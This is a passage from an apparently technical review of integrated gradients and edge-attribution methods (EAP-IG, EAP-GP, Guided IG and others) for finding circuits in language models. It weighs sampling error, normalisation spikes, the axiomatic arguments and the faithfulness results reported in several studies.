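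Their remedy is to set the step count for each text separately, doubling it until the error is small enough. This takes less computation than it seems to, because the evenly spaced points for n steps are also among the points for 2n steps, so the earlier gradients can be reused. For the sigmoid, doubling from 2 would continue to 64 steps, where the sum is 0.96. One has to compare the sum with the known change in output, because waiting only until the sum stops changing would end the doubling too early, as it is practically zero at both 2 and 4 steps.

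*XU-RS* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to the prompts of language models, allocates steps in a similar way. It used 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference points and 2,048 for the other five. The total was 73,216 gradient evaluations, excluding the extra runs for checking, or 28% of the number needed to use 2,048 points for every reference. Even 512 points is about fifty times the number Marks and colleagues used for circuits.

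### How far the result reaches

The errors above 700% may be small in absolute terms, because the measure divides by the change in output and becomes very large when the model's probability for the text is close to its probability for the baseline. With an error of 700%, the sum of the scores differs from the true change in probability by 5.25 if that change is 0.75, but by only 0.07 if it is 0.01. Makino and colleagues report only the relative error.

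Their appendix gives weak evidence that small changes in the output are part of the explanation. It lists how many texts came within 5% by 1,000 steps for each combination of model and dataset, and 14 of the 1,200 did not. Nine of the 14 are from SST-2, four from AG News and one from 20 News. SST-2 has two classes, so the most even baseline has a probability of about 0.5 and the output can rise by at most about 0.5. With the twenty classes of 20 News, it can rise by about 0.95. The datasets with fewer classes had more failures, as expected if small changes matter, but 14 cases are few and the datasets differ in other ways, such as text length.

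The same list says something about depth, because the large versions have 24 layers and the base versions 12:

| Model | Texts not within 5% by 1,000 steps, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 |
| BERT-large | 4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 4 |

The deeper model did slightly worse in BERT and slightly better in RoBERTa. These results don't support the idea that integrated gradients becomes noisier with depth, but they aren't strong evidence against it either. Almost every text passed in every model, so the number of passes was unlikely to reveal a moderate effect.

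The study also differs from circuit research in the output it explains. Makino and colleagues explain a probability, which a softmax computes from the logits, while circuit researchers usually explain the difference between two logits. For two classes, the probability is a sigmoid of that difference, so it can jump suddenly even when the logit difference rises gently along the path. I expect fewer spikes when the logit difference is the output, but Makino and colleagues didn't test this.

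Most importantly, the study scores only input embeddings, not internal components. Its explanation of the noise partly applies to internal components too. IG-inputs and conductance use the same path between two inputs, so if ten points on that path miss a spike in the gradients of the embeddings, they can also miss it in the gradients of neurons and heads. The remedy applies less well, because it needs a total to compare the scores with, which IG-inputs lacks. A researcher using IG-inputs could still check the scores of the embeddings, which must add up to the change in output, because the same backward passes also give the embeddings' gradients.

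More direct evidence comes from Zhang and Wang's test on single heads, in which ten steps removed most of the error on one task in GPT-2 but hardly any on another in Pythia. Because each head moved alone, the remaining error is presumably sampling error, which would mean that ten steps are nearly enough for the GPT-2 task but far too few for the Pythia task.

### Normalisation near zero

Language models have a built-in source of spikes. RMSNorm, the form of layer normalisation in many current models, divides a vector by its root-mean-square, the square root of the average of its squared entries. A small constant ε prevents division by zero:

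RMSNorm(x) = x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Take ε = 0.00001, leave out the learned weights, and scale a vector with a root-mean-square of 1 up from zero. At the point α on the path, the size of the output is

s(α) = α / √(α² + ε)

This rises from 0 to almost exactly 1, but half of the rise occurs by α = 0.002 and 99% by α = 0.022. The gradient is 316 at zero and only about 0.01 at α = 0.1, the first of ten evenly spaced points. Ten steps therefore recover about 0.1% of the change.

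The result now depends heavily on which end of the path the sum includes. Hanna and colleagues leave out the baseline, so their sum misses the spike, while Marks and colleagues include it, which counts the spike as if it filled the entire first interval.

| Steps | Share of the change recovered, without the baseline point | With the baseline point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 3,162% |
| 100 | 11% | 327% |
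| 1,000 | 84% | 116% |

It takes about 3,200 steps to come within 5% by either rule.

This is close to the worst case. It arises when the whole vector entering the normalisation starts from zero, which a researcher can avoid. With a counterfactual prompt as the baseline, the path runs between two vectors of similar length, and even the midpoint of two unrelated vectors has about 71% of that length. Setting a single head or neuron to zero is also fairly safe, because the rest of the residual stream remains. The vector's size matters too. If its root-mean-square is 0.01 instead of 1, ε is no longer negligible, the rise spreads over much of the path, and ten steps recover about 84% of the rise.

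### Choosing where to sample

If the gradient changes quickly in only one part of the path, one can put more of the points there. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, did this for image classifiers. Their method, RiemannOpt, measures how fast the gradient changes along the path for 200 images, finds the points that minimise an upper bound on the error, and reuses those points for every other image. On about 40,000 ImageNet photographs and the classifier InceptionV3, the relative error was as follows:

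| Steps | Evenly spaced points | Chosen points |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71% | 40% |
| 32 | 37% | 22% |
| 64 | 17% | 12% |
| 128 | 7% | 7% |

The gain is largest when there are few steps, as in circuit research. But the method relies on the sensitive stretch being in the same place for every input. In photographs that brighten from black, the gradient consistently changes fastest at about α = 0.1, where the classifier starts to recognise the picture. In the texts that Makino and colleagues studied, the position varied widely, so a single schedule for all prompts would probably help much less. An exact alternative exists for networks made only of piecewise linear operations, but it takes about 14,000 gradient computations per image in large models and can't handle attention or layer normalisation.

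Swain and Singhi also point out that the relative error is only a lower bound on the true error, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low and make the sum look right. Passing the conservation check is therefore necessary but not sufficient for accurate scores.

Rankings may tolerate considerable sampling error. In *Strengthening Interpretability*, Singhi and Kumari (2024) varied the step count from 8 to 128 and measured the insertion score, which tracks how quickly a classifier's confidence returns as pixels are added in order of their attribution. For InceptionV3, the score rose only from 0.129 at 32 steps to 0.135 at 128, while Swain and Singhi's relative error in the sums fell from 37% to 7% over the same range. The order of the pixels was therefore about as useful at 32 steps as at 128, even though the sums were much less accurate. This is encouraging for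 finding circuits with few steps, since that also depends on order. However, a picture has many neighbouring pixels that can stand in for one another, and a circuit may not have such interchangeable parts.

### Gradients that really fluctuate

The idea that gradients in deep networks are inherently noisy goes back to Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They were studying why very deep networks are hard to train, rather than attribution. In their simplest experiment, they took a network that maps one number to another, with 200 ReLU neurons per layer, and plotted its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient varied like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which the value at one input is unrelated to the value at the next.

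They then proved how fast this happens. In a plain network, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls with the number of layers L as

1 / 2ᴸ

For networks with skip connections, which add each layer's output to its input as a transformer does, the decline is much slower. With batch normalisation and a factor β that scales down what each layer adds, the correlation is roughly

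1 / (β√L)

Their model predicts a typical correlation of 0.7 for 100 layers with β = 0.1, and 0.1 with β = 1. The correlation is practically zero in a plain network of that depth. Experiments on small photographs, using convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, showed the same contrast. To fix this, they set the initial weights so that the network starts out as a linear function, which allowed them to train networks of about 200 layers without skip connections.

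This result is a weak basis for claims about today's language models. The analysis applies to untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. Transformers also have the skip connections that mostly prevent shattering. The theorems don't cover attention or layer normalisation, so they don't establish how much shattering remains in a trained transformer.

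Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, made the connection to attribution. They suggested that the speckled maps that integrated gradients produces for photographs may reflect the true behaviour of shattered gradients. If so, averaging over many nearby points should cancel the noise. Their method, SmoothTaylor, drops the baseline and the path. It draws R random points z around the input x and computes

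SmoothTaylorᵢ(x) = (1/R) × Σᵣ (xᵢ − zᵢ⁽ʳ⁾) × ∂f(z⁽ʳ⁾)/∂xᵢ

The points must be far enough from x to reach regions with different gradients. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each small region, and very small perturbations stay in the same region as x. Goh and colleagues found that such perturbations gave poor results.

SmoothTaylor was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two classifiers and scored on two measures, where lower is better. The first score is lower when the classifier's output falls faster as the highest-scoring patches are replaced with random values, and the second is lower when the map is smoother. On DenseNet121, integrated gradients with a black baseline and 50 steps scored 23.63 on the first measure, and SmoothTaylor's best result with a fixed noise level was 21.13. Integrated gradients with a single random-noise image as the baseline scored 21.51,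 so changing the baseline gave about 85% of the improvement without any smoothing around the input. SmoothTaylor had a clearer advantage in smoothness, scoring 1.12 to 1.28 against 1.52 for the black baseline.

A further version, which adjusts the amount of noise for each image, lowered the first measure to 19.55. But it searches for the noise level that minimises that same measure, so part of the improvement comes from optimising for the measure itself. Smoothness is also a questionable goal outside images. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring neurons in an MLP have no special relation to each other.

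### Changing the path

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, examined the output and gradients along the straight line from a black image to a photograph. The output changed mostly near the beginning. From α = 0.3 onwards it hardly changed, even though the gradients remained large, because they pointed in directions other than the path's. Such gradients add positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to others, with a total near zero. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points of the path were correlated, so irrelevant pixels accumulated scores that would have cancelled out if the gradients were random from step to step. This is the second kind of noise, and it is nearly the opposite of shattering, in which gradients at nearby points are unrelated.

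To reduce the noise, Guided IG uses the model's gradients to determine the path. At each step, it finds the 10% of unfinished pixels whose gradients are smallest in absolute value and moves only those towards their final values. Pixels with large gradients are left until later, in the hope that their gradients will be smaller by then. In principle, the scores still add up to the change in output, because this holds for any path from the baseline to the input.

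To measure noise without knowing the right scores, Kapishnikov and colleagues computed scores along loops that run from an image through two random points and back. Each loop has a reverse loop with the opposite scores, so each pixel's average score over all loops is zero, and they treated any nonzero score as error. Over 10,000 loops, the mean squared error of Guided IG was lower by a factor of 3.6 to 5.2, depending on the classifier. This doesn't establish that its scores are better, because the exact scores for a single loop needn't be zero. A method that moves pixels while their gradients are small will also tend to produce smaller scores, which reduces the squared error even if the scores are no better.

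Other tests were mostly favourable. In one, Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well the scores picked out the pixels that people had marked as part of the object, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For an Inception classifier on ImageNet, the result rose from 0.655 to 0.712. On retinal scans it fell from 0.833 to 0.619, but it rose to 0.863 when they forced the path to return to the straight line at 20 points.

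Later measurements suggest that Guided IG reduces one kind of noise but increases the other. In Swain and Singhi's tests, its relative error was 79% with 16 steps and 61% with 128, compared with 7% for ordinary integrated gradients with 128 steps. Singhi and Kumari noticed that its maps looked starkly different on a GPU and a CPU, and it was the least stable of the methods they tested when they compressed the images slightly. Each step depends on the gradients at the previous one, so small numerical differences can change the path. A later method, EAP-GP, also uses an adaptive path, but for the edges of language models.

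Singhi and Kumari were mainly checking IDGI, a 2023 method that keeps the path but redistributes the credit at each step. If gᵢ is the gradient for feature i and d is the change in output during the step, the feature receives

d × gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ²

This removes the gradients that cancel out, and it improved most image scores. The exceptions were all in networks with residual connections, and Singhi and Kumari could not explain them. Circuits pose a more basic problem because the squares are never negative, so at each step every feature gets a score with the same sign as d. A head that pushes against the right answer while the output rises would appear to support it.

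### Recent work on noise

The work from 2025 and 2026 continues along both lines. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average the scores over many baselines spread along the straight line. They prove that this is the same as giving each gradient on the path a weight, and that under uniform sampling it reduces the variance from gradient noise to a third. The weight is simply α, so gradients near the input count most:

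score = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × [∂F(x(α))/∂xᵢ] dα

But the weight also shrinks the signal. If a feature's true gradient is constant, the score falls to half its unweighted value, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to √(1/3), or about 0.58, of its own, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the signal. The method helps only if the informative gradients lie near the input, where saturation is often worst. It also loses the usual form of conservation, since the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average along the path.

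The most thorough recent study of paths is *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026). They argue that the straight line introduces an image's broad shapes and fine texture at the same rate, and that the texture causes erratic gradients early in the path. Their method uses singular value decomposition to break the difference between the baseline and the image into components, and the path introduces the components that account for most of the difference first. An overlap parameter controls how strictly the path keeps to this order, and at a value of 1 the method becomes ordinary integrated gradients.

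Kim and colleagues measured how much confidence a classifier gains when one adds the highest-scoring pixels first, minus how much it keeps when one removes them first. On ImageNet with the ResNet18 classifier, this difference was 0.159 for integrated gradients and 0.342 for the alternative method, which took about 16% more computing time when both used 200 steps. The advantage held across three classifiers and three datasets. It also appeared in tests that retrained the classifier after removing pixels, and in tests that compared the pixel scores with the object's position.

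A smaller test in the appendix puts this in perspective. On 500 images, they repeated the comparison with three baselines:

| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.156 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.304 | 0.314 |

With a blurred baseline, the two methods perform almost equally well. As with SmoothTaylor, much of the problem that seemed to come from the straight-line path came from the black baseline. A counterfactual prompt is more like the blurred image than the black one, because it keeps most of the input and removes one piece of information. This is a reason to expect less of this noise in circuit research, although none of these studies measured it there.

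Kim and colleagues also tried their method on text, using 500 examples per dataset and three versions of BERT. With the setting that worked best for images, it did worse than ordinary integrated gradients in three of four cases. With the overlap close to 1, it only matched ordinary integrated gradients, and they present the method as one for images. The largest components of a matrix of token embeddings don't seem to capture the gist of a sentence the way the largest components of a photograph capture its shapes.

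The same test also compares integrated gradients with a single gradient multiplied by the input. Integrated gradients did better for DistilBERT (6 layers) and in both tests of BERT-base (12 layers). For BERT-large (24 layers), the single gradient did better, scoring 0.195 against 0.162. This is the only result among these studies that suggests integrated gradients do worse in a deeper language model, and it comes from one model and one dataset of film reviews.

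## The case for keeping integrated gradients

Defenders of integrated gradients for internal components cite its axioms and the circuits it finds. The argument from axioms is older but applies only to some versions of the method. The circuits are the better argument, because averaging gradients along a path often finds much more faithful circuits than using a single gradient, with little extra computation.

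### Five requirements

The axiomatic argument for internal components comes from Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post in which the AI safety organisation calls integrated gradients "a decent attribution method". Apollo Research wanted to measure how strongly the features of one layer affect those of the next. Let z be the activations of the first layer, b their baseline, and F the function that computes one feature of the next layer from them. The scores of the individual activations should then meet five requirements:

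1. **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same F give the same scores.
2. **Conservation.** The scores add up to F(z) − F(b).
3. **No credit for irrelevant activations.** If F doesn't depend on an activation, its score is zero.
4. **Linearity.** If F is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
5. **Consistency under a change of coordinates.** If one rotates the axes so that the vector z − b lies along a single axis, that axis gets all the credit and the other axes get none.

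According to Apollo Research, the first four requirements leave only path methods and averages of them, and the fifth leaves only the straight line.

The reason for the fifth is that the axes of a hidden layer are largely a matter of choice. One can describe the same activation vector by its neurons or by any other set of directions, and a direction in which the vector has no component shouldn't get credit. Suppose that two activations, z₁ and z₂, both go from 0 to 1, and that

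F = (z₁ + z₂) × (z₁ − z₂)²

Written in terms of the sum s = z₁ + z₂ and the difference d = z₁ − z₂, this is F = s × d². The sum goes from 0 to 2, while the difference is 0 at both ends. On the straight line the difference stays at 0 throughout, so it gets no credit. A path that moves z₁ first and z₂ afterwards takes the difference up to 1 and back down again, and gives it a score of

∫₀¹ 2t² dt − ∫₀¹ 2(2 − t)t dt = 2/3 − 4/3 = −2/3

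The sum gets +2/3, so conservation holds, but the method credits a direction that is inactive in both states. Moving z₂ first gives the same scores, so averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, doesn't change them.

### Do the requirements single out integrated gradients?

The weak step is the claim that the first four requirements leave only path methods. Apollo Research took it from the cost-sharing theorem that Lundstrom and colleagues had already shown does not hold for neural networks. Their counterexample uses a path on which some activation reverses direction. It meets all four requirements, yet it can give an activation a negative score even if the output never falls as the activations move towards their actual values, which no average of monotone paths can do. They leave open whether every method that meets the four requirements is at least an average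 of paths of some kind.

Whether the fifth requirement fixes part of this depends on how one reads it. Read literally, it excludes very little. A monotone path never changes a coordinate that has the same value at both ends, so the Shapley value also meets the requirement if one recalculates it on the rotated axes. In the example, recalculating it for s and d gives the difference a score of zero.

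The requirement restricts the choice of path only if the path stays the same when the axes change, as Apollo Research assumes in its proof sketch. The credit for d is then the integral of ∂F/∂d over the path's movements in d. For this to be zero for every F, the path can't have any net movement in d at any point. That excludes every detour, monotone or not, so the straight line is the only path method that meets the requirement. Adding the axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues used to repair the theorem also excludes methods that aren't path methods. On this reading, the uniqueness claim holds with six requirements instead of five.

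*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that several other sets of axioms also lead to integrated gradients. The original argument for the straight line relied on symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee a straight line, because a path can be straight when the features have equal values and bend when they don't. Among methods that use a single monotone path, symmetry is enough if we also require that converting units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't affect the scores.

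An example from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn shows where the axioms stop being persuasive for circuits. When both variables in F = x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ go from 0 to 2, integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and x₂ a share of 1/101, because x₁ enters the product a hundred times. The Shapley value gives each variable half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this naive, but equal scores are better for someone who wants to know which components the model needs, because setting either variable to zero removes the entire output. They think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method, and treat the axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients is suitable.

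For circuits, the argument's main limitation is that it applies only to activations that move in a straight line. Marks and colleagues move all the features of a sublayer together along a straight line, so the argument largely applies to their version. EAP-IG moves the prompt and lets the activations follow a curve, so the argument doesn't cover it, and it doesn't even satisfy conservation. The fifth requirement also matters less for neurons than for directions in the residual stream, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives an MLP natural axes.

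Apollo Research also had no principled way to choose the baseline. If each layer's baseline is its average activation, the scores don't add up from one layer to the next, because a nonlinear layer doesn't turn the average of its inputs into the average of its outputs. To combine scores from many prompts, Apollo Research took the square root of the sum of the squared scores, so that positive and negative scores would not cancel. This works in practice, but the combined scores no longer satisfy conservation.

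### How EAP-IG scores edges

The practical case rests mainly on the experiments of Hanna and colleagues. For a pair of prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", EAP-IG works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and record the output of every component.
2. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m equal steps. With m = 5, the blends contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean prompt.
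3. Run the model on each blend. Then run a backward pass from the loss, which is the task metric with its sign reversed, to get the gradient at the input of every component.
4. Average the m gradients.
5. For the edge from component u to component v, multiply the average gradient at v's input by the difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs.

One then averages each edge's score over all the pairs. A greedy search uses these averages to build the circuit, starting with only the logits. At each step it adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into components already in the circuit, so every component has a route to the output. A final step removes components that receive nothing from the rest of the circuit.

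Averaging also makes it possible to use a metric for which a single gradient is useless. The difference between two logits requires the researcher to name a right and a wrong answer. KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, works for any task. One measures how far the patched model's predictions q are from the normal predictions p:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

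The gradient of this divergence with respect to logit i is qᵢ − pᵢ. Ordinary edge attribution patching takes the gradient on the clean prompt with nothing patched, where q equals p. The divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

On a blended prompt the two distributions differ. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.6 on the blend, the gradient for that logit is −0.3, so the backward pass starts from a nonzero gradient. The last of the five blends is the clean prompt and still contributes nothing, but this scales all the scores by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

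### Faithfulness compared with a single gradient

Hanna and colleagues tested the method in GPT-2 small on six tasks. They built circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges, aiming to keep at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges.

| Task | Example | Faithfulness of EAP-IG compared with EAP |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | "… John gave a bottle of milk to" (Mary) | Similar; both level off at about 0.6 |
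| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" (she) | Similar; both exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" (42 or later) | About 0.1 higher in small circuits |
| Capitals | "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania) | At least 0.2 higher at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | Much higher; EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" (gems) | Much higher, and the gap grows with size |

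When both methods used the same metric, EAP-IG was never clearly worse than EAP. On subject–verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low, though the model needs it. Many of the heads EAP selected received no input from the rest of the circuit, and at 100 and 200 edges the final step removed everything. The low score is the kind of false negative Nanda had warned about, and averaging gradients over the path prevented it.

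The results on indirect objects are less favourable. Circuits built from exact patching effects quickly exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while both gradient methods stayed near 0.6. EAP-IG did not fall short in this way when Hanna and colleagues used KL divergence instead of the logit difference. On the category task, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges and did better than exact patching. Hanna and colleagues are suspicious of this result, because a circuit can also score well by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

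They repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, using 100 examples per task. Whenever the methods differed noticeably, EAP-IG was better, though EAP no longer failed completely on any task. Measuring the faithfulness of the finished circuits took the most time, so EAP-IG's extra backward passes added little to the total running time.

### Why it works with so few steps

Hanna and colleagues found only partial support for the idea that EAP-IG finds better circuits because its scores are closer to the exact patching effects. The correlation between its scores and the exact effects was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than for EAP. But its average error was only slightly smaller than EAP's, and the difference was much smaller than either method's error. When they compared the rankings of all 32,491 edges, EAP was closer to exact patching. EAP-IG was closer only among roughly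 the top 50 edges. That is enough to explain the better circuits, since most edges hardly matter and leaving out one important edge can ruin a circuit.

The number of steps mattered little. They tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on the greater-than task, but three or more worked about equally well, and they chose five to be safe. The sampling error described in the previous section therefore seems to do little harm to circuit finding on these tasks.

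They also tried a version with no intermediate points, which averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. Full EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. This version is the trapezoidal rule with a single interval, and it is exact if the gradient changes at a constant rate along the path. It also gives the correct score in the saturated example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the gradient is 0 at the input and 1 at the baseline. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives a score of 1. Most of the improvement over EAP may therefore come from including the gradient on the corrupted prompt, rather than from integrating along the path. That still supports averaging gradients, but it weakens the argument that the method works because it approximates an integral that satisfies good axioms.

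### Overlap is a poor test

Earlier studies evaluated EAP by how many components its circuits shared with circuits that researchers had found by hand. EAP did well, so methods that needed more computation seemed unnecessary. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the circuit found by hand for indirect objects. Its faithfulness was 0%, while the corresponding circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%.

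Overlap between the circuits for different tasks is also hard to interpret. The circuits for capitals and for categories have an overlap of 0.58, measured as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The category circuit keeps 61% of the performance on capitals, while the capital circuit keeps only 20% of the performance on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both numbers. Overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across all pairs of tasks, but mainly because circuits with almost no overlap fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed.

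Comparisons of attribution methods should therefore measure what the circuits do, and EAP-IG has a clear advantage on that test. Hanna and colleagues did not test circuit completeness, because they thought it would take too much computation and could not see how to choose sensible ablations.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues chose integrated gradients after comparing it and a single gradient with exact patching. They used 30 prompts in which a verb has to agree with a subject on the far side of a relative clause, and plotted the estimated effect of every feature and error term against its exact effect. The single gradient was accurate for most of them but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients came much closer. They show the improvement only in scatter plots and don't quantify it.

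Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable in the same places in GPT-2 small. This agreement is useful because the models, components and tasks were all different. The missing edge to the first MLP in Hanna and colleagues' tests also fits the pattern.

However, the faithfulness results of Marks and colleagues are weak evidence about the value of integrated gradients. They tested the circuits on prompts that contained different words from the prompts used to find them. Because components in early layers often respond to particular words, Marks and colleagues left the first third of each circuit out of the test. This probably excluded most of the components for which the choice of method had made a difference. They also didn't build circuits with single gradients for comparison.

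They used the same scores to look for unwanted signals in a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. In the training data, gender predicted the profession perfectly. There was no counterfactual prompt, so they estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. People rated the 30 features with the largest estimated effects at 81.5 out of 100 for how easy they were to interpret, against 52.8 for random features. Many features in the circuit responded to gendered names and pronouns, and a person could then pick out those features for removal. Moderate errors in the scores do little damage here, because the scores only have to bring the right features to someone's attention.

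### Agreement with ablation, and saturated softmaxes

Some practitioners make the stronger claim that, in their experience, gradient scores are almost identical to the effects of ablating each component, especially with integrated gradients. Their evidence comes largely from the simple tasks that researchers usually study. Sceptics object that a single gradient predictably fails when a softmax is saturated, though they don't know how often this happens in modern language models.

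A softmax turns a set of scores into weights that add up to 1, and attention heads use it to decide which tokens to read from. Suppose that a head chooses between two tokens and the score of the first is higher by 10. The weight on the first token is then

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10)) ≈ 0.99995

and its slope is w(1 − w), or about 0.000045. If the corrupted prompt turns the lead of 10 into a deficit of 10, the weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The single gradient predicts a change of only 20 × 0.000045, or 0.0009. A head that has learned to attend to one token with near certainty is likely to be important, so this is a bad place for a method to go blind.

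Integrated gradients largely fixes the problem if the score difference moves evenly along the path:

| Gradients used | Estimated change in the weight (true value 1.00) |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt only | 0.0009 |
| Clean and corrupted prompts | 0.0009 |
| 5 steps | 0.86 |
| 10 steps | 1.00 |

Averaging the gradients at the two ends of the path fails as badly as using a single gradient, because the softmax is saturated at both ends. Only the gradients at points in between reflect the change. This is the best reason to keep integrating along the whole path, even though the shortcut did well in most tests.

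The claim about ablation is too strong as a general statement. A correlation above 0.8 is good, but Hanna and colleagues found that the errors still mattered when added up over thousands of edges. Zhang and Wang's uneven results for single heads are also evidence against the general claim.

### Changing the path with EAP-GP

Some researchers accept the case for averaging gradients but object to doing so along a straight line. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the gradient for one edge in the indirect-object task was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. They argue that points in these saturated regions make the scores unreliable.

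The argument isn't fully convincing. A flat stretch correctly contributes nothing to the integral, because the output isn't changing there. Sample points on that stretch are wasted, but this matters only when there are few sample points in total. It is also unclear how many edges have a gradient near zero at both ends. If most did, the average of the two end gradients would rank edges badly, yet Hanna and colleagues obtained faithful circuits from it.

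In EAP-GP, the model itself determines the path. The path starts at the clean activations. At each step, the method measures the squared distance between the model's current output and its output for the corrupted prompt:

distance = ‖G(current) − G(corrupted)‖²

EAP-GP then moves the activations one step in the direction that reduces this distance fastest. Dividing by the length of the gradient keeps the step from shrinking in flat regions. After k steps, EAP-GP averages the gradients of the loss at the points it visited and multiplies the average by the total change in activation, as EAP-IG does.

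The path is meant to end at the corrupted activations, but the update rule doesn't guarantee this. The output can approach its corrupted value even if the activations haven't reached theirs. The result is therefore better described as an average over informative points than as an integral between two states, so it has to be justified by the circuits it finds rather than by the axioms.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues repeated the six tasks on GPT-2 small, with five steps for both methods. With 97.5% of the edges removed, which leaves about 810, the circuits kept the following share of the model's performance:

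| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 56.9% | 62.5% | 80.1% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 75.9% | 84.6% | 96.1% |
| Gender bias | 90.1% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Capitals | 60.5% | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Categories | 45.6% | 55.6% | 67.2% |
| Greater-than | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

In the first two columns, EAP-IG beats EAP on all six tasks, which confirms the earlier result. EAP-GP adds a large further gain on three of them, including the 17.7 points on indirect objects that Zhang, Dong and colleagues give as their headline figure. Across the six tasks and seven circuit sizes, EAP-GP beats EAP-IG in 34 of 42 comparisons.

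EAP-GP is slower than EAP-IG, taking 233 seconds on the indirect-object task compared with 50. More steps would probably not help EAP-IG catch up on performance, given how little they helped Hanna and colleagues, so EAP-GP's gains seem to come from its path. But its advantage on indirect objects nearly disappears in GPT-2 XL, where it is never more than 2.6 points and EAP-IG does better at two of the seven sizes. On the category task, EAP-GP still leads by 3 to 14 points in that model. The greater-than results are also inconsistent. For the same 97.5% setting, the main text gives 97.6% for EAP-IG and 99.8% for EAP-GP, while the appendix gives the figures above, which put EAP-IG ahead.

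### A failed attempt to reproduce the gain

The later test of EAP-GP went badly for it. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, wanted to know whether training a model to resist adversarial attacks makes its circuits smaller. The study compares two versions of GPT-2 small, one with ordinary further training and one with adversarial training. To decide which attribution method to use, Elimadi ran both on 200 indirect-object prompts and calculated the area under the curve of faithfulness against the number of edges:

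| Model | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | −0.97 |
| Adversarial training | 0.60 | −0.70 |

A negative area means that, over much of the range, the circuits performed worse than the model with every edge corrupted. To check whether disconnected components caused this, Elimadi rebuilt the circuits with a greedy search. This raised the area by 0.81 for EAP-IG but only 0.48 for EAP-GP, so the gap between the two methods widened.

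These numbers are less dramatic than they look. The maximum area is about 10.4, so EAP-IG's area of 0.87 is also low. Elimadi put the number of edges on a logarithmic scale, which gives circuits of 1 to 180 edges as much weight as all larger circuits combined. In the model with ordinary training, EAP-IG's circuits had negative faithfulness at every size tested up to 64 edges, and their faithfulness reached 0.87 only at 1,000 edges. The sizes for which Zhang, Dong and colleagues list results on GPT-2 small, from about 230 to 810 edges, cover only an eighth of the scale. Elimadi also corrupted the prompts differently, by swapping the two names, whereas Zhang, Dong and colleagues replaced one of them with a third name.

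The implementation is a larger source of doubt. No public code for EAP-GP existed at the time, so Elimadi wrote a version from the published description. This version calculates a single path at the input and uses it for every edge, instead of a separate path for each component. Elimadi can't rule out a bug and draws no general conclusion about EAP-GP. The test is weak evidence that the method is bad, but it shows that the published description isn't enough to reproduce the gain reliably. EAP-GP takes almost five times as long as EAP-IG, so it's worth checking that it performs better on the task at hand before using it.

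## The case for changing the backward pass instead

Averaging gradients along a path treats every part of the network alike, but much of a transformer is linear, and a single gradient is already exact for a linear operation. The errors arise at normalisation, the softmax in the attention heads, the activation functions in the MLPs, and products of two activations. It may therefore be enough to correct the gradient at those operations, which takes a single backward pass and requires no path or step count.

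### Layer-wise relevance propagation

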